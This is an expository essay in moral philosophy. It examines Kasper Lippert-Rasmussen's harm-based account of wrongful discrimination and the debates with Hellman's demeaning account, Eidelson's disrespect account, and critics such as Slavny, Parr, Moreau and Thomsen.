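# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's critique of disrespect and social-meaning accounts of wrongful discrimination

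## Three accounts of what makes discrimination wrong

Almost everyone agrees that discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion can be a serious moral wrong. People agree much less about what makes it wrong, and philosophers largely neglected the question until recently. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political theorist at Aarhus University in Denmark, has argued since 2006 that wrongful discrimination is wrong chiefly because of the harm it does. He has also argued at length against two rival accounts, one based on disrespect and the other on the public meaning of discriminatory acts.

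A simple case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* shows how the accounts differ. An employer who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman.

On the harm-based account, the firing is wrong because it leaves someone worse off. The woman loses her job and may suffer humiliation, and the firing may help keep women as a group worse off than men. On this account, a firing that left nobody worse off would not be wrong, though it might still reflect badly on the employer's character.

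The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson developed the disrespect account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). On this account, the employer acted wrongly because of how he reached his decision. He treated the woman's sex as a reason to give her interests less weight, which it is not. He therefore failed to respect her moral status, meaning how much she and her interests count morally in their own right.

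Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, defends the demeaning account. In her view, the firing is wrong because of what it publicly expresses. Given the history of women's exclusion from work and the employer's power over his employee, firing a woman for her sex marks women as people of lesser worth, whatever this employer privately thinks.

### What counts as discrimination

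Before asking what makes discrimination wrong, Lippert-Rasmussen asks what it is. In the broadest sense, to discriminate is only to differentiate between people, which nobody can avoid doing. He is interested in a narrower kind, which he calls group discrimination. In *Private Discrimination* (2006), Lippert-Rasmussen set out three conditions for it, and he kept their substance in his book *Born Free and Equal?* (2014):

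1. The agent treats one person differently from how the agent treats, or would treat, someone else.
2. The difference is to that person's disadvantage, or the agent believes that it is.
3. What explains the difference is that the two people belong to different socially salient groups, or that the agent believes they do.

The words "or would treat" cover an employer with an all-female staff who dismisses a woman but would have kept a man. Disadvantage, in this definition, means faring worse than other people, not worse than before. A private aid agency that spends most of its money on white, middle-aged Protestant men discriminates against everyone else, even if its gifts leave nobody poorer.

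The condition about explanation excludes cases where a disadvantage falls on one group for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a world in which no woman dies before 1,000 and no man lives past 70. If a hospital can save only one patient, and always saves the one who has lived the fewest years, it will always choose a man over a woman. Its doctors do not discriminate against women, because they attach no importance to sex as such.

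A group is socially salient when perceived membership of it shapes how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. Groups defined by sex, race or religion are socially salient, while people with green eyes are not such a group. In an example from the 2014 book, an admissions officer prefers one applicant to another because he likes people from Omaha who did well at sports in high school. His decision is unjust, but it is not group discrimination, because those people are not a socially salient group. It would have been group discrimination if he had preferred the applicant because she was white and the other applicant was black.

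Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of group discrimination leaves open whether it is wrong. Hellman (2014), in her review of *Born Free and Equal?*, doubted that the definition could be this neutral. She could not see how he could justify excluding an employer who rejects an applicant for her freckles, but including one who rejects her for her sex, without already having a view about what makes discrimination wrong. She suggested that discrimination may be what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an interpretive concept, in which people share the practice and the stock examples but disagree about the values behind them. If so, the inquiry should start with undisputed cases rather than a definition. It would work out what was wrong with, for example, the racial segregation of American public institutions before the 1960s, and use the answer to sort the doubtful cases. Hellman granted that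 this view is controversial and needs more argument than a review has room for.

Her objection has some force against the reasons that Lippert-Rasmussen had given in 2006. One was a point about usage, that nearly all the groups on whose behalf people complain of discrimination are socially salient. The other was that idiosyncratic treatment seldom does serious harm, since applicants rejected for having green eyes can try another employer and will dismiss the first as eccentric. Harm is a moral consideration, and on his own theory the decisive one. Another of his definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "quasi-moralized", depends even more on moral considerations, because it covers only acts that belong to a widespread pattern and are harmful or disrespectful for that reason.

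Even so, the objection may not weaken Lippert-Rasmussen's account much, because he denies that salience matters morally in itself. He finds no moral difference between racial discrimination against African Americans and an otherwise similar bias against anyone with an ancestor from Inverness, apart from the harms and hatreds that usually accompany the former. Salience, then, marks out a class of cases in which harm is common. Luara Ferracioli, in another review of *Born Free and Equal?*, thought this class too narrow. A job candidate who loses out because the committee chair dislikes attached ear lobes seems to her a victim of discrimination. But she allowed that people can settle such disagreements by stipulation and address the moral question either way.

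The firing is a case of direct discrimination, in which the decision depends on the person's group membership. In indirect discrimination, a rule that does not mention a group puts its members at an unjustified disadvantage. For example, an employer who fires everyone under five feet ten, for no good reason, will fire more women than men. Intention does not distinguish the two kinds. An employer may discriminate directly through a bias he sincerely disavows, and another may choose a height rule to get rid of women. History often matters, however. In Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 example, an employer hires for physical strength because the job involves heavy machinery. Whether he indirectly discriminates against women depends on why the machines require such strength. If male dominance explains their design, he may be involved in indirect discrimination, perhaps blamelessly.

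In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) also gives some weight to the difference between wrongful and impermissible discrimination. Discrimination is wrongful when it wrongs the people who suffer it, giving them a complaint. It is impermissible when the agent ought not to do it, all things considered. Whether an act wrongs someone affects whether it is permissible, but so do other considerations. The political philosophers Adam Slavny and Tom Parr give an example in *Harmless Discrimination* (2015). A man who has gained nothing personally from the advantages men enjoy loses a job under an affirmative action policy. The policy is pro tanto wrong in his case, meaning that something about it counts morally against it. But if it makes opportunities fairer overall, that benefit may outweigh the wrong.

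### Harm, disadvantage and desert

According to *Born Free and Equal?*, wrongful discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would be in some suitable alternative in which it did not happen. Harm to bystanders counts as well as harm to the target. Lippert-Rasmussen combines this account with desert-prioritarianism, a general theory of moral value that he takes from the American philosopher Richard Arneson. On this theory, giving someone a gain or sparing them a loss has more moral value the more well-being is at stake, the worse the person's life would otherwise go, and the more the person deserves the benefit. The right act is the one that produces the most moral value. The theory is therefore consequentialist, but unlike utilitarianism, it does not count a unit of well-being the same whoever receives it. It gives equality no value in itself. Lippert-Rasmussen leaves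 open exactly how much weight each factor has.

The weighting helps him explain some common moral judgements. Ordinary discrimination tends to harm people who are already worse off, while affirmative action tends to benefit them, so the two differ morally even though both treat people unequally based on group membership. For the same reason, discrimination against a stigmatised minority is usually worse than an eccentric bias against the privileged.

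He also answers critics who say that a harm-based account leaves nothing distinctive about the wrong of discrimination. He concedes that no special moral principle applies to it, but argues that the harms are of special kinds. Stigma spreads, so if people treat one African American as tainted, others will suffer too, whereas an insult to one green-eyed person leaves other green-eyed people unharmed. Harm also accumulates. One refusal in a society otherwise free of discrimination may do almost no damage, but once a person has been refused enough times, the damage from each further refusal rises steeply. He therefore applies the theory to sets of acts as well as to single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the pattern of discrimination would be the same without one employer's small contribution, it is hard to see how the pattern's harm makes his act wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen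 has to reply that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, a principle that he borrows from Derek Parfit and that needs its own defence.

A theory of this kind can also permit discrimination, or even require it. Ferracioli supposes that barring women from full-time work would give disabled people, the elderly and children better care and better lives. If no other arrangement produced more weighted value, Lippert-Rasmussen would have to favour the ban. Ferracioli thinks the ban would be morally unacceptable whatever its benefits, and proposes adding a constraint against treating anyone as a second-class citizen. Lippert-Rasmussen had answered a similar worry in 2006. He argued that where men are already better off, a sexist law is justified only if it spares men losses larger than the gains it denies women. He added that rejecting such laws regardless of the gains and losses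 would require an absolute prohibition on discrimination, which few people accept. This reply helps him less with Ferracioli's example, because the people who gain from the ban are badly off, so the priority he gives to the worse off counts in its favour.

The phrase "worse off" also needs a baseline. We can tell whether the employer discriminated by comparing the fired woman with the men he kept, but to tell whether he harmed her, we have to compare her life with the life she would otherwise have had. Slavny and Parr set out three versions of that alternative that Lippert-Rasmussen considers. On what he calls the Straightforward Account, she is harmed if she is worse off than she would have been had this act not occurred. The No-Discrimination Baseline also excludes any later discriminatory acts by other people. On the Ideal Baseline, everyone else behaves permissibly from that moment on.

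His own example shows why the choice of baseline matters. In the 1930s, the head of a German university discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over promotion, which drives him out of the country. The lecturer settles in the United States and does far better there than he would have in Germany. On the Straightforward Account he suffers no harm, so the harm-based account seems to imply that the head did nothing wrong. The other baselines compare the lecturer's American life with a career in a Germany that did not go on to persecute him, and he may well be worse off by that comparison.

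### Harmless discrimination

A variant of the lecturer's case illustrates the main objection to the harm-based account. Suppose the fired woman soon finds a better-paid job. Her former employer has persuaded everyone that her work was poor, nobody ever learns his real motive, and the firing does not worsen the position of women in general. He still seems to have wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this variant to illustrate an argument that Slavny and Parr made with their own cases.

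Slavny and Parr designed those cases to block the replies open to Lippert-Rasmussen about the German university. He can say that the lecturer's good fortune was a coincidence the head had no reason to expect, that the act fed a wider practice of persecution, or that the lecturer was harmed after all when judged against a better baseline. Slavny and Parr therefore imagine Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being near dark-skinned students. Having read *Born Free and Equal?*, she believes that it would be wrong to harm them. She rejects them, but only after making sure that Oxford will create extra places for them. The applicants do not mind which of the two universities they attend, and Helen hides her discrimination well enough that it encourages no one else. She prevents the harm deliberately, her act supports no wider practice, and changing the baseline makes no difference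 because nobody was going to wrong the applicants later.

One could still reply that the applicants suffer a local harm, because they lose one particular good, the place at Cambridge, even though Oxford makes up for it. Slavny and Parr therefore offer cases that remove this harm too. In one, Helen rejects nobody and merely adds the offer from Oxford. In another, a teacher who hands out undeserved detentions spares pupils from ethnic minorities because she prefers to avoid their company. In a third, a racist votes against hiring a black applicant, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

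These stripped-down cases are less troublesome for Lippert-Rasmussen than they look, because the supposed victims no longer suffer the disadvantage that his definition of discrimination requires. The teacher treats the minority pupils better than the others, so she discriminates against the others by his definition, and their undeserved detentions do harm them. The voter knows that his vote will change nothing, so a defender of the harm-based account can doubt that the voter discriminates against the applicant. The original Helen case is harder to dismiss, since she does refuse some applicants a place that she gives to others. A defender cannot comfortably call the lost place the harm that makes her act wrong, because every act of discrimination involves some disadvantage of that sort. Every such act would then be pro tanto wrong by definition, which Lippert-Rasmussen denies.

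Slavny and Parr also make an argument that does not depend on harmless cases. Without the offers from Oxford, Helen's rejections would do serious harm. Yet her racist reason would still seem to be part of what makes them wrong, and most people would condemn her before hearing about the consequences. If so, harm is at best one of the things that make discrimination wrong.

Lippert-Rasmussen replies that such cases reveal a bad character, not a wrong act, as he had already argued about beneficial discrimination in *Private Discrimination*. The employer may have had every reason to expect that he would harm the woman, and people with his dispositions do a great deal of damage on other occasions, so he is open to plenty of criticism even if this firing was not wrong. Slavny and Parr answer that the reply is arbitrary if intentions affect the permissibility of other acts but not of discrimination,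 and has very implausible implications if they never affect it. Suppose someone will kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, and she robs it purely for the thrill. If intentions never affect permissibility, she acts permissibly. This example makes the reply harder to accept but does not refute it, because anyone who already assesses acts separately from agents will say of both the robbery and the firing that the act was permissible and the agent deplorable.

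Other defenders of the harm-based account accept that the employer wronged the woman and look for a harm to explain it. In *Harm and Discrimination* (2018), Katharina Berndt Rasmussen set out to improve Lippert-Rasmussen's account in this way. She proposes that being the object of a bad motive or a negative attitude is itself a harm, though a "non-welfarist" one, meaning that it need not lower the victim's well-being. Slavny and Parr had already objected to stretching the notion of harm this way. They argued that if every objectionable attitude counts as a harm, the harm-based account absorbs its rivals and is no longer an alternative to them.

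Shu Ishida still ties the wrong to well-being. He holds that the woman has a reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination, and that the firing frustrates this preference even if her life goes better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what makes the preference reasonable. If it is reasonable because discrimination is harmful, the argument is circular, and if it is reasonable for some other reason, that reason explains the wrong, not harm. Arneson has suggested instead that an act is wrong when it breaks a rule whose general observance would reduce harm. A rule against all discrimination might pass that test even though it covers a few harmless cases, because people who judged case by case would make too many mistakes. But the woman's complaint would then rest on what usually happens to other people, which is an odd basis for a complaint about what her employer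 did to her.

### The exchanges in order

- 2006: Lippert-Rasmussen publishes *Private Discrimination*, with an early version of his definition, his desert-prioritarian account, and a critique of the legal theorist Larry Alexander's respect-based view. A second article, *The Badness of Discrimination*, appears in the same year.
- 2008: Hellman publishes *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the main statement of the demeaning account.
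- 2014: Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* defends the harm-based account at book length and criticises Hellman's theory. Hellman reviews the book in May.
- 2015: Eidelson publishes *Discrimination and Disrespect*, and Slavny and Parr publish their objection from harmless discrimination.
- 2017: Lippert-Rasmussen reviews Eidelson's book.
- 2018: Lippert-Rasmussen returns to the disrespect account in "Respect and Discrimination", a chapter in a volume of essays on Alexander's influence.
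- 2025: In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that any single feature explains the wrong in every case.

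## Whether a demeaning message makes discrimination wrong

If an employer fires a woman because of her sex, hides his reason and happens to leave her better off, the harm-based account cannot easily explain what he did wrong. Hellman's account seems better able to explain it, because it makes the wrong depend on the public meaning of the firing rather than on how the woman's life goes afterwards.

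### Hellman's account

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman asks when it is morally wrong to draw distinctions between people. She starts from the principle that all people have equal moral worth. This principle allows treating people differently, since a university can reject an applicant without suggesting that he matters less than the applicants it admits. But some distinctions do deny people's equal worth, and Hellman calls these demeaning. As the philosopher Stephen Kershnar explains in his review of the book, one person demeans another when she both expresses that the other is less worthy of concern and respect and has power over the other.

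What an act expresses depends on context and convention, and much of the context is historical. Distinctions based on membership of a long-mistreated group tend to carry a message that other distinctions lack. In an example from Times Higher Education's review of the book, an admissions officer reads that students whose first names begin with D are more likely to get D grades, and starts rejecting them. A rejected applicant called David has reason to be annoyed, but the officer has not demeaned him, because people called David have no history of cruel and unfair treatment. Hellman accepts the consequence that a stupid and inaccurate way of selecting people need not be wrong.

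Hellman thinks demeaning people requires power because it means putting them down, which takes more than an insulting message. An employee who spits at her boss sends such a message, but in Hellman's view she does not normally lower the boss's status. Hellman adds that demeaning requires a higher status only "in most instances".

Hellman works out what a distinction expresses from the words, the speaker and the context. She thinks the correct answer is the one people would reach in ideal conditions for knowing and judging the facts. Everyone in a society could therefore misread an act, and a group's feeling demeaned does not settle whether the act demeans its members. An act can also demean people who do not feel humiliated. In a later article, *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), Hellman argues that racial segregation wronged even the people who defied it and so escaped humiliation.

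Hellman gives separate arguments for setting intention aside. A law that sorts people by sex as a convenient proxy for another trait still classifies them by sex, whatever the legislators' aim. A bad purpose is also neither necessary nor sufficient to make a classification wrong. An employer who keeps women out of dangerous jobs for their own protection may mean well and still demean them. In her view, the wrong of discrimination lies in how the agent treats people, and a purpose is a fact about the agent rather than about that treatment.

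Whether Hellman's account can explain the wrong in the secret firing depends on what her ideal interpreters know. Everyone who looks at the case thinks the woman lost her job for poor work. If the interpreters know only what the public knows, the firing expresses nothing about women, and neither Hellman's account nor the harm-based account can explain why it is wrong. If they know the true reason, the firing does demean her, but a meaning that nobody could detect is public only in a very loose sense. Hellman could answer that the employer's basis for choosing whom to fire is part of his act, while his opinion of women is not. She would still need to specify what the interpreters know, and Kershnar notes that she leaves those conditions largely unexplored.

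### What the act has to express

Lippert-Rasmussen criticises this account and a related one by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon in the fifth chapter of *Born Free and Equal?*. According to Hellman's review of the book, he points out ambiguities, offers friendly amendments and then looks for cases that the amended account cannot explain. The ambiguity that causes Hellman the most trouble concerns the content of the message.

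If an act demeans people only when it expresses that they have lesser moral worth, the account is well grounded, because the wrong consists in publicly denying the principle of equal moral worth, which hardly anyone rejects. But the account then covers too few cases. An employer who will not hire women as drivers because he thinks they drive badly expresses a low opinion of their driving, but he need not express that women matter less than men. If a milder negative message is enough, the account covers this employer, but the principle of equal moral worth no longer explains why he acts wrongly. People can think poorly of a group's abilities or choices and still hold that its members count as much as anyone else.

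When Hellman wrote her review in 2014, some American states gave same-sex couples the same rights and responsibilities as other couples but refused to call their unions marriages. Critics objected that the refusal marked these couples as inferior. Since the couples had equal legal rights, the critics' main ground for complaint was the message, and an account based on social meaning seems well suited to such a case.

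On the strict reading, however, the account does not condemn these laws. They may have expressed that gay couples' unions were inferior, but Hellman grants that they probably did not express that gay people have lesser moral worth. On the looser reading, the laws were wrong because they ranked the unions. But a legislator who voted for them could accept that gay people have equal moral worth and deny that the state must therefore honour every kind of union equally. To answer him, Hellman would need a further principle about when a state may rank its citizens' relationships, which is what the two sides in the dispute over marriage disagreed about.

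The case is not easy for Lippert-Rasmussen either, because he has to find a harm in laws that withheld only a word. He can point to stigma, which he counts among the typical harms of discrimination. His verdict would then depend on whether withholding the word in fact stigmatised gay people or worsened an existing stigma, and on how much worse off this left them.

Hellman called the argument "an insightful critique" and did not try to rebut it. She found some of the chapter's other arguments less successful but did not say which. In an article of the same year, she describes the wrong as expressing denigration from a position of power, and sketches a modification for laws that lack segregation's clear symbolic meaning. But people can denigrate a person's worth or merely their relationships, so the word "denigration" does not remove the ambiguity.

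A defender could try to show that a message about unions amounts, in context, to a message about persons. For example, a segregation-era sign reserving a waiting room for white passengers did not mention anyone's moral worth, and only the surrounding history made its meaning plain. In a society where people regard marriage as a mark of full adulthood, perhaps nobody can rank gay unions lower without ranking gay people lower. This argument may rescue the strict reading for some marriage laws, although Hellman's concession suggests that she did not find it convincing at the time. It is less helpful in the case of the employer with views about women's driving. The dilemma therefore does not refute the claim that it is wrong to express that people have lesser moral worth, but it does refute the more ambitious claim that this one uncontroversial principle explains the wrong in the whole range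 of cases that people recognise as wrongful discrimination.

### Whose power counts

In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen also objects to the requirement of power, because it seems odd to rule out by definition that people with little or no social power can discriminate wrongfully. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau has since developed a similar objection. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a male student keeps a female classmate out of a study group because she is a woman. The two have the same standing in the class, yet he seems able to demean her.

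In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau argues that Hellman gives too little weight to power relations between social groups. Hellman's examples mostly concern institutional roles, such as employer and employee or teacher and pupil. Moreau changes the spitting example so that a white employee spits at her African American boss in front of their white colleagues. The employee cannot affect her boss's position in the company, but she can lower his social status because her act draws on the history between white and black Americans. Similarly, a white child who taunts an Indigenous classmate with a racist stereotype can lower his standing in the classroom, though both are only pupils. Hellman says that her verdicts would change if there were a hierarchy among the pupils or if circumstances at work were unusual. Moreau objects that power relations between social groups are present in most situations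 and should not be treated as an exception.

This objection requires a small correction to Hellman's account. If power includes the standing of a person's group as well as the person's office, her account gives the right result in all of Moreau's cases. The correction does not fully answer Lippert-Rasmussen, since members of a low-status group would still be unable to demean members of a dominant one in most circumstances. That is a defect if a Black landlord who turns away white tenants out of contempt wrongs them in the same way as a white landlord who turns away Black tenants, but Hellman can say that he wrongs them in some other way or does them a lesser wrong.

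Moreau thinks a second problem is more serious. Many restaurants require waitresses to wear tight clothes and high heels, while waiters may dress comfortably. This dress code sends a message about women, but it also restricts their movements, which gives them less power at work than their male colleagues, and denies them a choice over their appearance that the men have. These effects help keep women in a lower position regardless of any message. The code also burdens pregnant employees, transgender employees and members of some religions, but it seems to overlook these groups rather than express that they are inferior.

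Moreau expects Hellman to reply that indirect discrimination is a separate wrong, which her account of demeaning acts does not aim to explain. That reply covers the groups that the code overlooks but not the waitresses, because the code singles them out by sex and so discriminates against them directly. Even so, the example refutes only the view that a message is all that matters in direct discrimination. The dress code can be wrong both because of what it expresses and because of how it restricts women. In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Andrea Sangiovanni thinks Moreau's view is closer to accounts based on meaning than Moreau suggests.

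### Whether meaning matters in itself

According to Ferracioli, Lippert-Rasmussen also objects that members of a society see no objectionable meaning in many discriminatory acts. Hellman can answer that they have misread the acts, since on her view a whole society can be mistaken. But this answer leaves her facing Kershnar's question of why anyone would have a claim against treatment that infringes no other right and that nobody in the society regards as demeaning.

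Kershnar imagines a custom in which black men tip their hats to white men, who do not return the gesture. If everyone took part willingly and nobody disapproved, he finds it hard to see whom the custom would wrong. He admits that such willingness is unlikely. Many people will disagree about the example, thinking that a hierarchy is no better when people are too used to it to notice it. Kershnar also assumes that people can owe each other nothing beyond what rights and fairness require, and Hellman has no reason to accept that.

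Eidelson, here on Lippert-Rasmussen's side, raises a related objection that does not need this assumption. He doubts that conventional meaning matters morally in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who utters a slur because he does not know what the word means locally. If the word hurts nobody and his ignorance is innocent, its meaning alone hardly seems to make uttering it wrong. If the word does hurt someone, the hurt can explain the wrong. If he knew or should have known what he was saying, his disregard for his listeners can explain it. The meaning seems to add nothing in either case, and Hellman's account turns into a version of one of its rivals.

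Hellman could reply that, on her definition, a tourist does not demean the people he talks to because he has no power over them. But the same doubt arises about a foreign manager who makes the same innocent mistake in front of his new staff, since he does have power over them.

Eidelson still thinks that conventions can give people strong moral reasons. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he separates basic disrespect, which lies in the attitude that an act manifests, from disrespect that exists only because a convention marks the act as disrespectful. Police officers who infer criminality from race because they hold certain people in contempt show basic disrespect. Other officers might make such inferences on sound statistical evidence and without contempt. Eidelson thinks that they should still refrain, because the long association of these inferences with contempt makes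 them likely to cause deep hurt. The convention thus gives these officers a strong moral reason through the harmful effects of appearing to show disrespect. Eidelson also thinks that conventions are open to moral criticism. The convention against spitting at people deprives nobody of anything worth having, but a convention that marked every use of race as an insult, including measures to integrate schools, could prevent a lot of good, and he thinks that courts should help to reform it.

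One reply is that Eidelson's objection misdescribes the account. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Sangiovanni among others, an act's meaning is the attitude that observers can reasonably attribute to the agent in the circumstances. Identifying that meaning requires an evaluative judgement, so neither a survey of local conventions nor a psychological study of the agent would be enough. Nobody who understands the tourist's situation could reasonably attribute contempt to him, so he expresses none, and the account no longer implies that he did wrong.

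The reply makes the account more precise, but it does not fully answer the objection. If reasonable observers know everything relevant about the agent's mind, they will usually attribute to him the attitude he has, and Hellman's account becomes hard to distinguish from a disrespect account. If they know less, they will sometimes reasonably attribute contempt to a person who feels none. Hellman's account then remains distinct, but it has to explain why a harmless act wrongs someone when the agent does not have the attitude attributed to him.

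Sangiovanni's explanation appeals to harm. He argues that people have an interest in social recognition, which means having others acknowledge the value of their identity and sense of self. An employer who fires a woman for her sex uses an established stigma against her. This changes the relation between them and makes it harder for her to value herself and to identify with the way she presents herself to the world. He calls this an expressive harm. The same dismissal would not cause this harm if there were no stigma attached to her sex, so the harm depends on the dismissal's meaning and cannot replace that meaning in the explanation.

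This shows that we sometimes need to refer to an act's meaning to explain why it is wrong, but not that meaning makes an act wrong apart from harm. Lippert-Rasmussen could add expressive harm to the harms he already recognises, alongside stigma and lost opportunities. Sangiovanni's proposal also fits open discrimination better than the secret firing. A woman who believes she lost her job for poor work may doubt her ability, but it is hard to see how a slight to her sex that she never learns of could damage her sense of her own value.

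Lippert-Rasmussen later treated Hellman's idea as a possible part of a larger theory. Moreau holds that several features can make discrimination wrong. In *Moreau on Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) called Hellman's suggestion a prima facie plausible account of why some discriminatory acts are wrong. Without endorsing Hellman's theory, he asked why Moreau should leave it off her list, since an act can have a demeaning meaning without having any of the features on it. The dilemma about what an act must express is much less of a problem for the idea in this more modest role, because one item on a list does not have to account for every case. Eidelson's objection still applies just as strongly, because an item belongs on the list only if it matters independently of the others.

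## Whether disrespect makes discrimination wrong

Eidelson locates the wrong in the attitude behind an act, not in its public meaning, so he can directly explain why the secret firing is wrong. The employer gave the woman's interests less weight because of her sex, even if nobody finds out and her life goes better afterwards. Whether this explanation succeeds depends on what disrespect is and whether it can make an act wrong or only reflects badly on the person who performs it.

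### Belief and deliberation

Larry Alexander gave an early version of the account in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* (1992). He argued that if someone mistakenly judges a person to have lesser moral worth and treats her accordingly, the treatment is wrong no matter how slight its effects. In this version, disrespect means acting on a false belief about moral status.

Eidelson's version concerns how the agent deliberates. Respecting a person as an equal means giving her interests the same weight as other people's unless there is good reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes trying to find out what her interests are. Eidelson also applies the idea to autonomy. An employer who assumes that a young woman will soon leave to have children, and ignores what she says about her plans, may fail to treat her as someone who decides the course of her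 own life.

People can fail to give others' interests their due without thinking badly of anyone. In *No Disrespect*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2023) imagines a man who correctly believes that women and men have equal moral status. Repressed shame about his own sexuality makes him loathe and fear women, and he often disregards their interests when he acts. Alexander's version does not cover him, because he has no false belief about women's status. Eidelson's version does, because he fails to give women's interests their due. It also covers people who act on a false belief, if the belief leads them to discount someone's interests. A belief that doesn't affect what a person does seems irrelevant. If two people exclude members of a group for the same statistical reasons, it would be strange to call only one of them disrespectful because of an opinion that played no part in the decision.

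Thomsen proposes a standard for when an agent gives someone's interests "less weight". Let *w* be the weight that her interests deserve and *g* the weight that the agent gives them. The agent disrespects her if the ratio *g*/*w* is lower for her than for the people he treats better. Suppose one employer gives group A's interests half the weight they deserve and group B's the correct weight, while a second employer gives A's interests the correct weight and B's twice the weight they deserve. Both employers are biased against A, and the ratio is lower for A in both cases. By this standard, firefighters who save babies before parrots do not disrespect the parrots, if babies have higher moral status and the firefighters give each creature's interests the weight they deserve.

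### The two experimenters

Lippert-Rasmussen bases his main objection, in *The Badness of Discrimination* (2006), on an example of two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals for a small benefit to humans. In the example, animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist justifiably but falsely believes that animals have lower status. The other correctly believes that they are equals but experiments on them anyway. On Alexander's version, only the scientist with the false belief acts disrespectfully, so her act should be worse. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that if either scientist acts worse, it is the one who accepts that animals are equals.

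Eidelson replies that both scientists show disrespect, whatever they believe, so the comparison does not isolate it. On his view, judging that someone has a certain status, in the sense that matters, means treating her interests as reasons for action, and neither scientist does this properly. He adds that the scientist who accepts equality also shows contempt, because at some level she recognises that animals' interests count equally but discounts them anyway. If the other scientist came by her false belief responsibly, she shows no contempt, which would explain why her act seems less bad. This reply defends Eidelson's version but not Alexander's.

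Lippert-Rasmussen answered in "Respect and Discrimination" (2018) with a pair of cases, which Thomsen retells using the rival English houses of York and Lancaster. Red and White both justifiably but falsely believe that Yorks have lower moral status than Lancasters. Both perform painful experiments, mainly out of conformity, Red only on Yorks and White only on Lancasters. White shows contempt, because she discounts the interests of people she believes count fully. Red does not, because she acts in line with her beliefs. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it unclear that White's act is more wrongful than Red's.

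In *Benjamin Eidelson, Discrimination and Disrespect*, an earlier review of the book, Lippert-Rasmussen (2017) noted that Eidelson might be using "realize" as a success verb when he explains contempt. A person can realise only what is true, so contempt would then require a correct belief about the victim's status. White meets this stricter condition for contempt too, since Lancasters do have full moral status.

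Red may not be free of contempt. Lippert-Rasmussen describes both experimenters as failing to give proper weight to the value they believe their subjects have. If Red gives Yorks even less weight than she thinks they deserve, she also shows some contempt, and the two cases differ only in degree. The comparison is clearer if she gives Yorks exactly the low weight she believes they deserve.

Even then, it tests only contempt. Red and White are both disrespectful in Eidelson's sense, so he could give up the claim that contempt makes an act worse and still hold that disrespect makes it wrong. He would then have to explain in some other way why the scientist who accepts equality seems to act worse than the one who does not. The obvious explanation is that she is more to blame. But if blame explains some of these judgements, it may also explain others that the disrespect account relies on.

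### Whether a wrong-making feature always makes an act seem worse

Thomsen sets out the reasoning behind Lippert-Rasmussen's comparisons as an argument with two premises:

1. If a feature makes acts wrong, then adding it to an act while keeping everything else the same makes the act seem morally worse.
2. In some cases, adding disrespect while keeping everything else the same does not make discrimination seem morally worse.

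It follows that disrespect does not make discrimination wrong. The argument is valid, and Thomsen defends its first premise by saying it requires only that our intuitions can generally detect moral differences.

The premise also assumes that we would notice a small difference in wrongness between the two cases. Even generally reliable intuitions might miss such a difference when something else dominates the case. Painful experiments on unwilling subjects are so bad that a further wrong might hardly register. Blame can also distort the comparison, since the scientist who accepts equality may seem so blameworthy that we fail to notice any extra wrong in what the other scientist does. Lippert-Rasmussen himself discusses this possibility.

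The premise also rests on the assumption that a wrong-making feature counts against an act in every setting, but many moral considerations do not work this way. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure does not make torture better. On Lippert-Rasmussen's own theory, how much a harm matters depends on how badly off the victim is and what she deserves. A defender of the disrespect account could similarly say that disrespect makes some acts wrong but adds nothing to the wrongness of others. She would have to explain when and why it matters, because otherwise she could use the same reply to dismiss any counterexample.

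Thomsen offers a case that avoids the distorting effect of blame. Two researchers are looking for a cure for a serious human disease. They could test it equally well on rats or on human volunteers, and either would be permissible. The case assumes that rats have lower moral status than humans, and both researchers choose rats for this reason. One gives the rats' interests less weight than they deserve, while the other weighs them correctly and reaches the same decision. The first researcher may deserve some blame, but her act seems no worse. Blame cannot explain why we see no extra wrong in her act, because the disrespectful researcher is also the more blameworthy one. The case is a weaker objection to Eidelson's account than to disrespect accounts in general, because his concerns the respect we owe to persons.

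Another of Thomsen's cases does involve persons. A student, Adam, is deciding whom to invite to a study group. He gives Fatima's interest in joining less weight because she is Arab, but he also enjoys the company of Arab people, and the two attitudes exactly cancel out. He therefore invites both Fatima and Christopher, who is white. Thomsen finds nothing wrong with the invitation, although Adam discounts Fatima's interests just as much as if he had left her out. Eidelson can reply that Adam does not discriminate against Fatima, since he treats her no worse than Christopher. Eidelson claims that discrimination is wrong when it manifests disrespect, which does not commit him to saying that everything a disrespectful person does is wrong.

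### Wrong acts and blameworthy agents

The rival diagnosis is that disrespect affects how we should judge the agent but not whether the act is wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen also gives this diagnosis of harmless discrimination. The diagnosis draws on a distinction that Scanlon made prominent in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). For example, a man who rescues a drowning person in the hope of a reward does what he ought to do, and his motive affects only how much credit he deserves.

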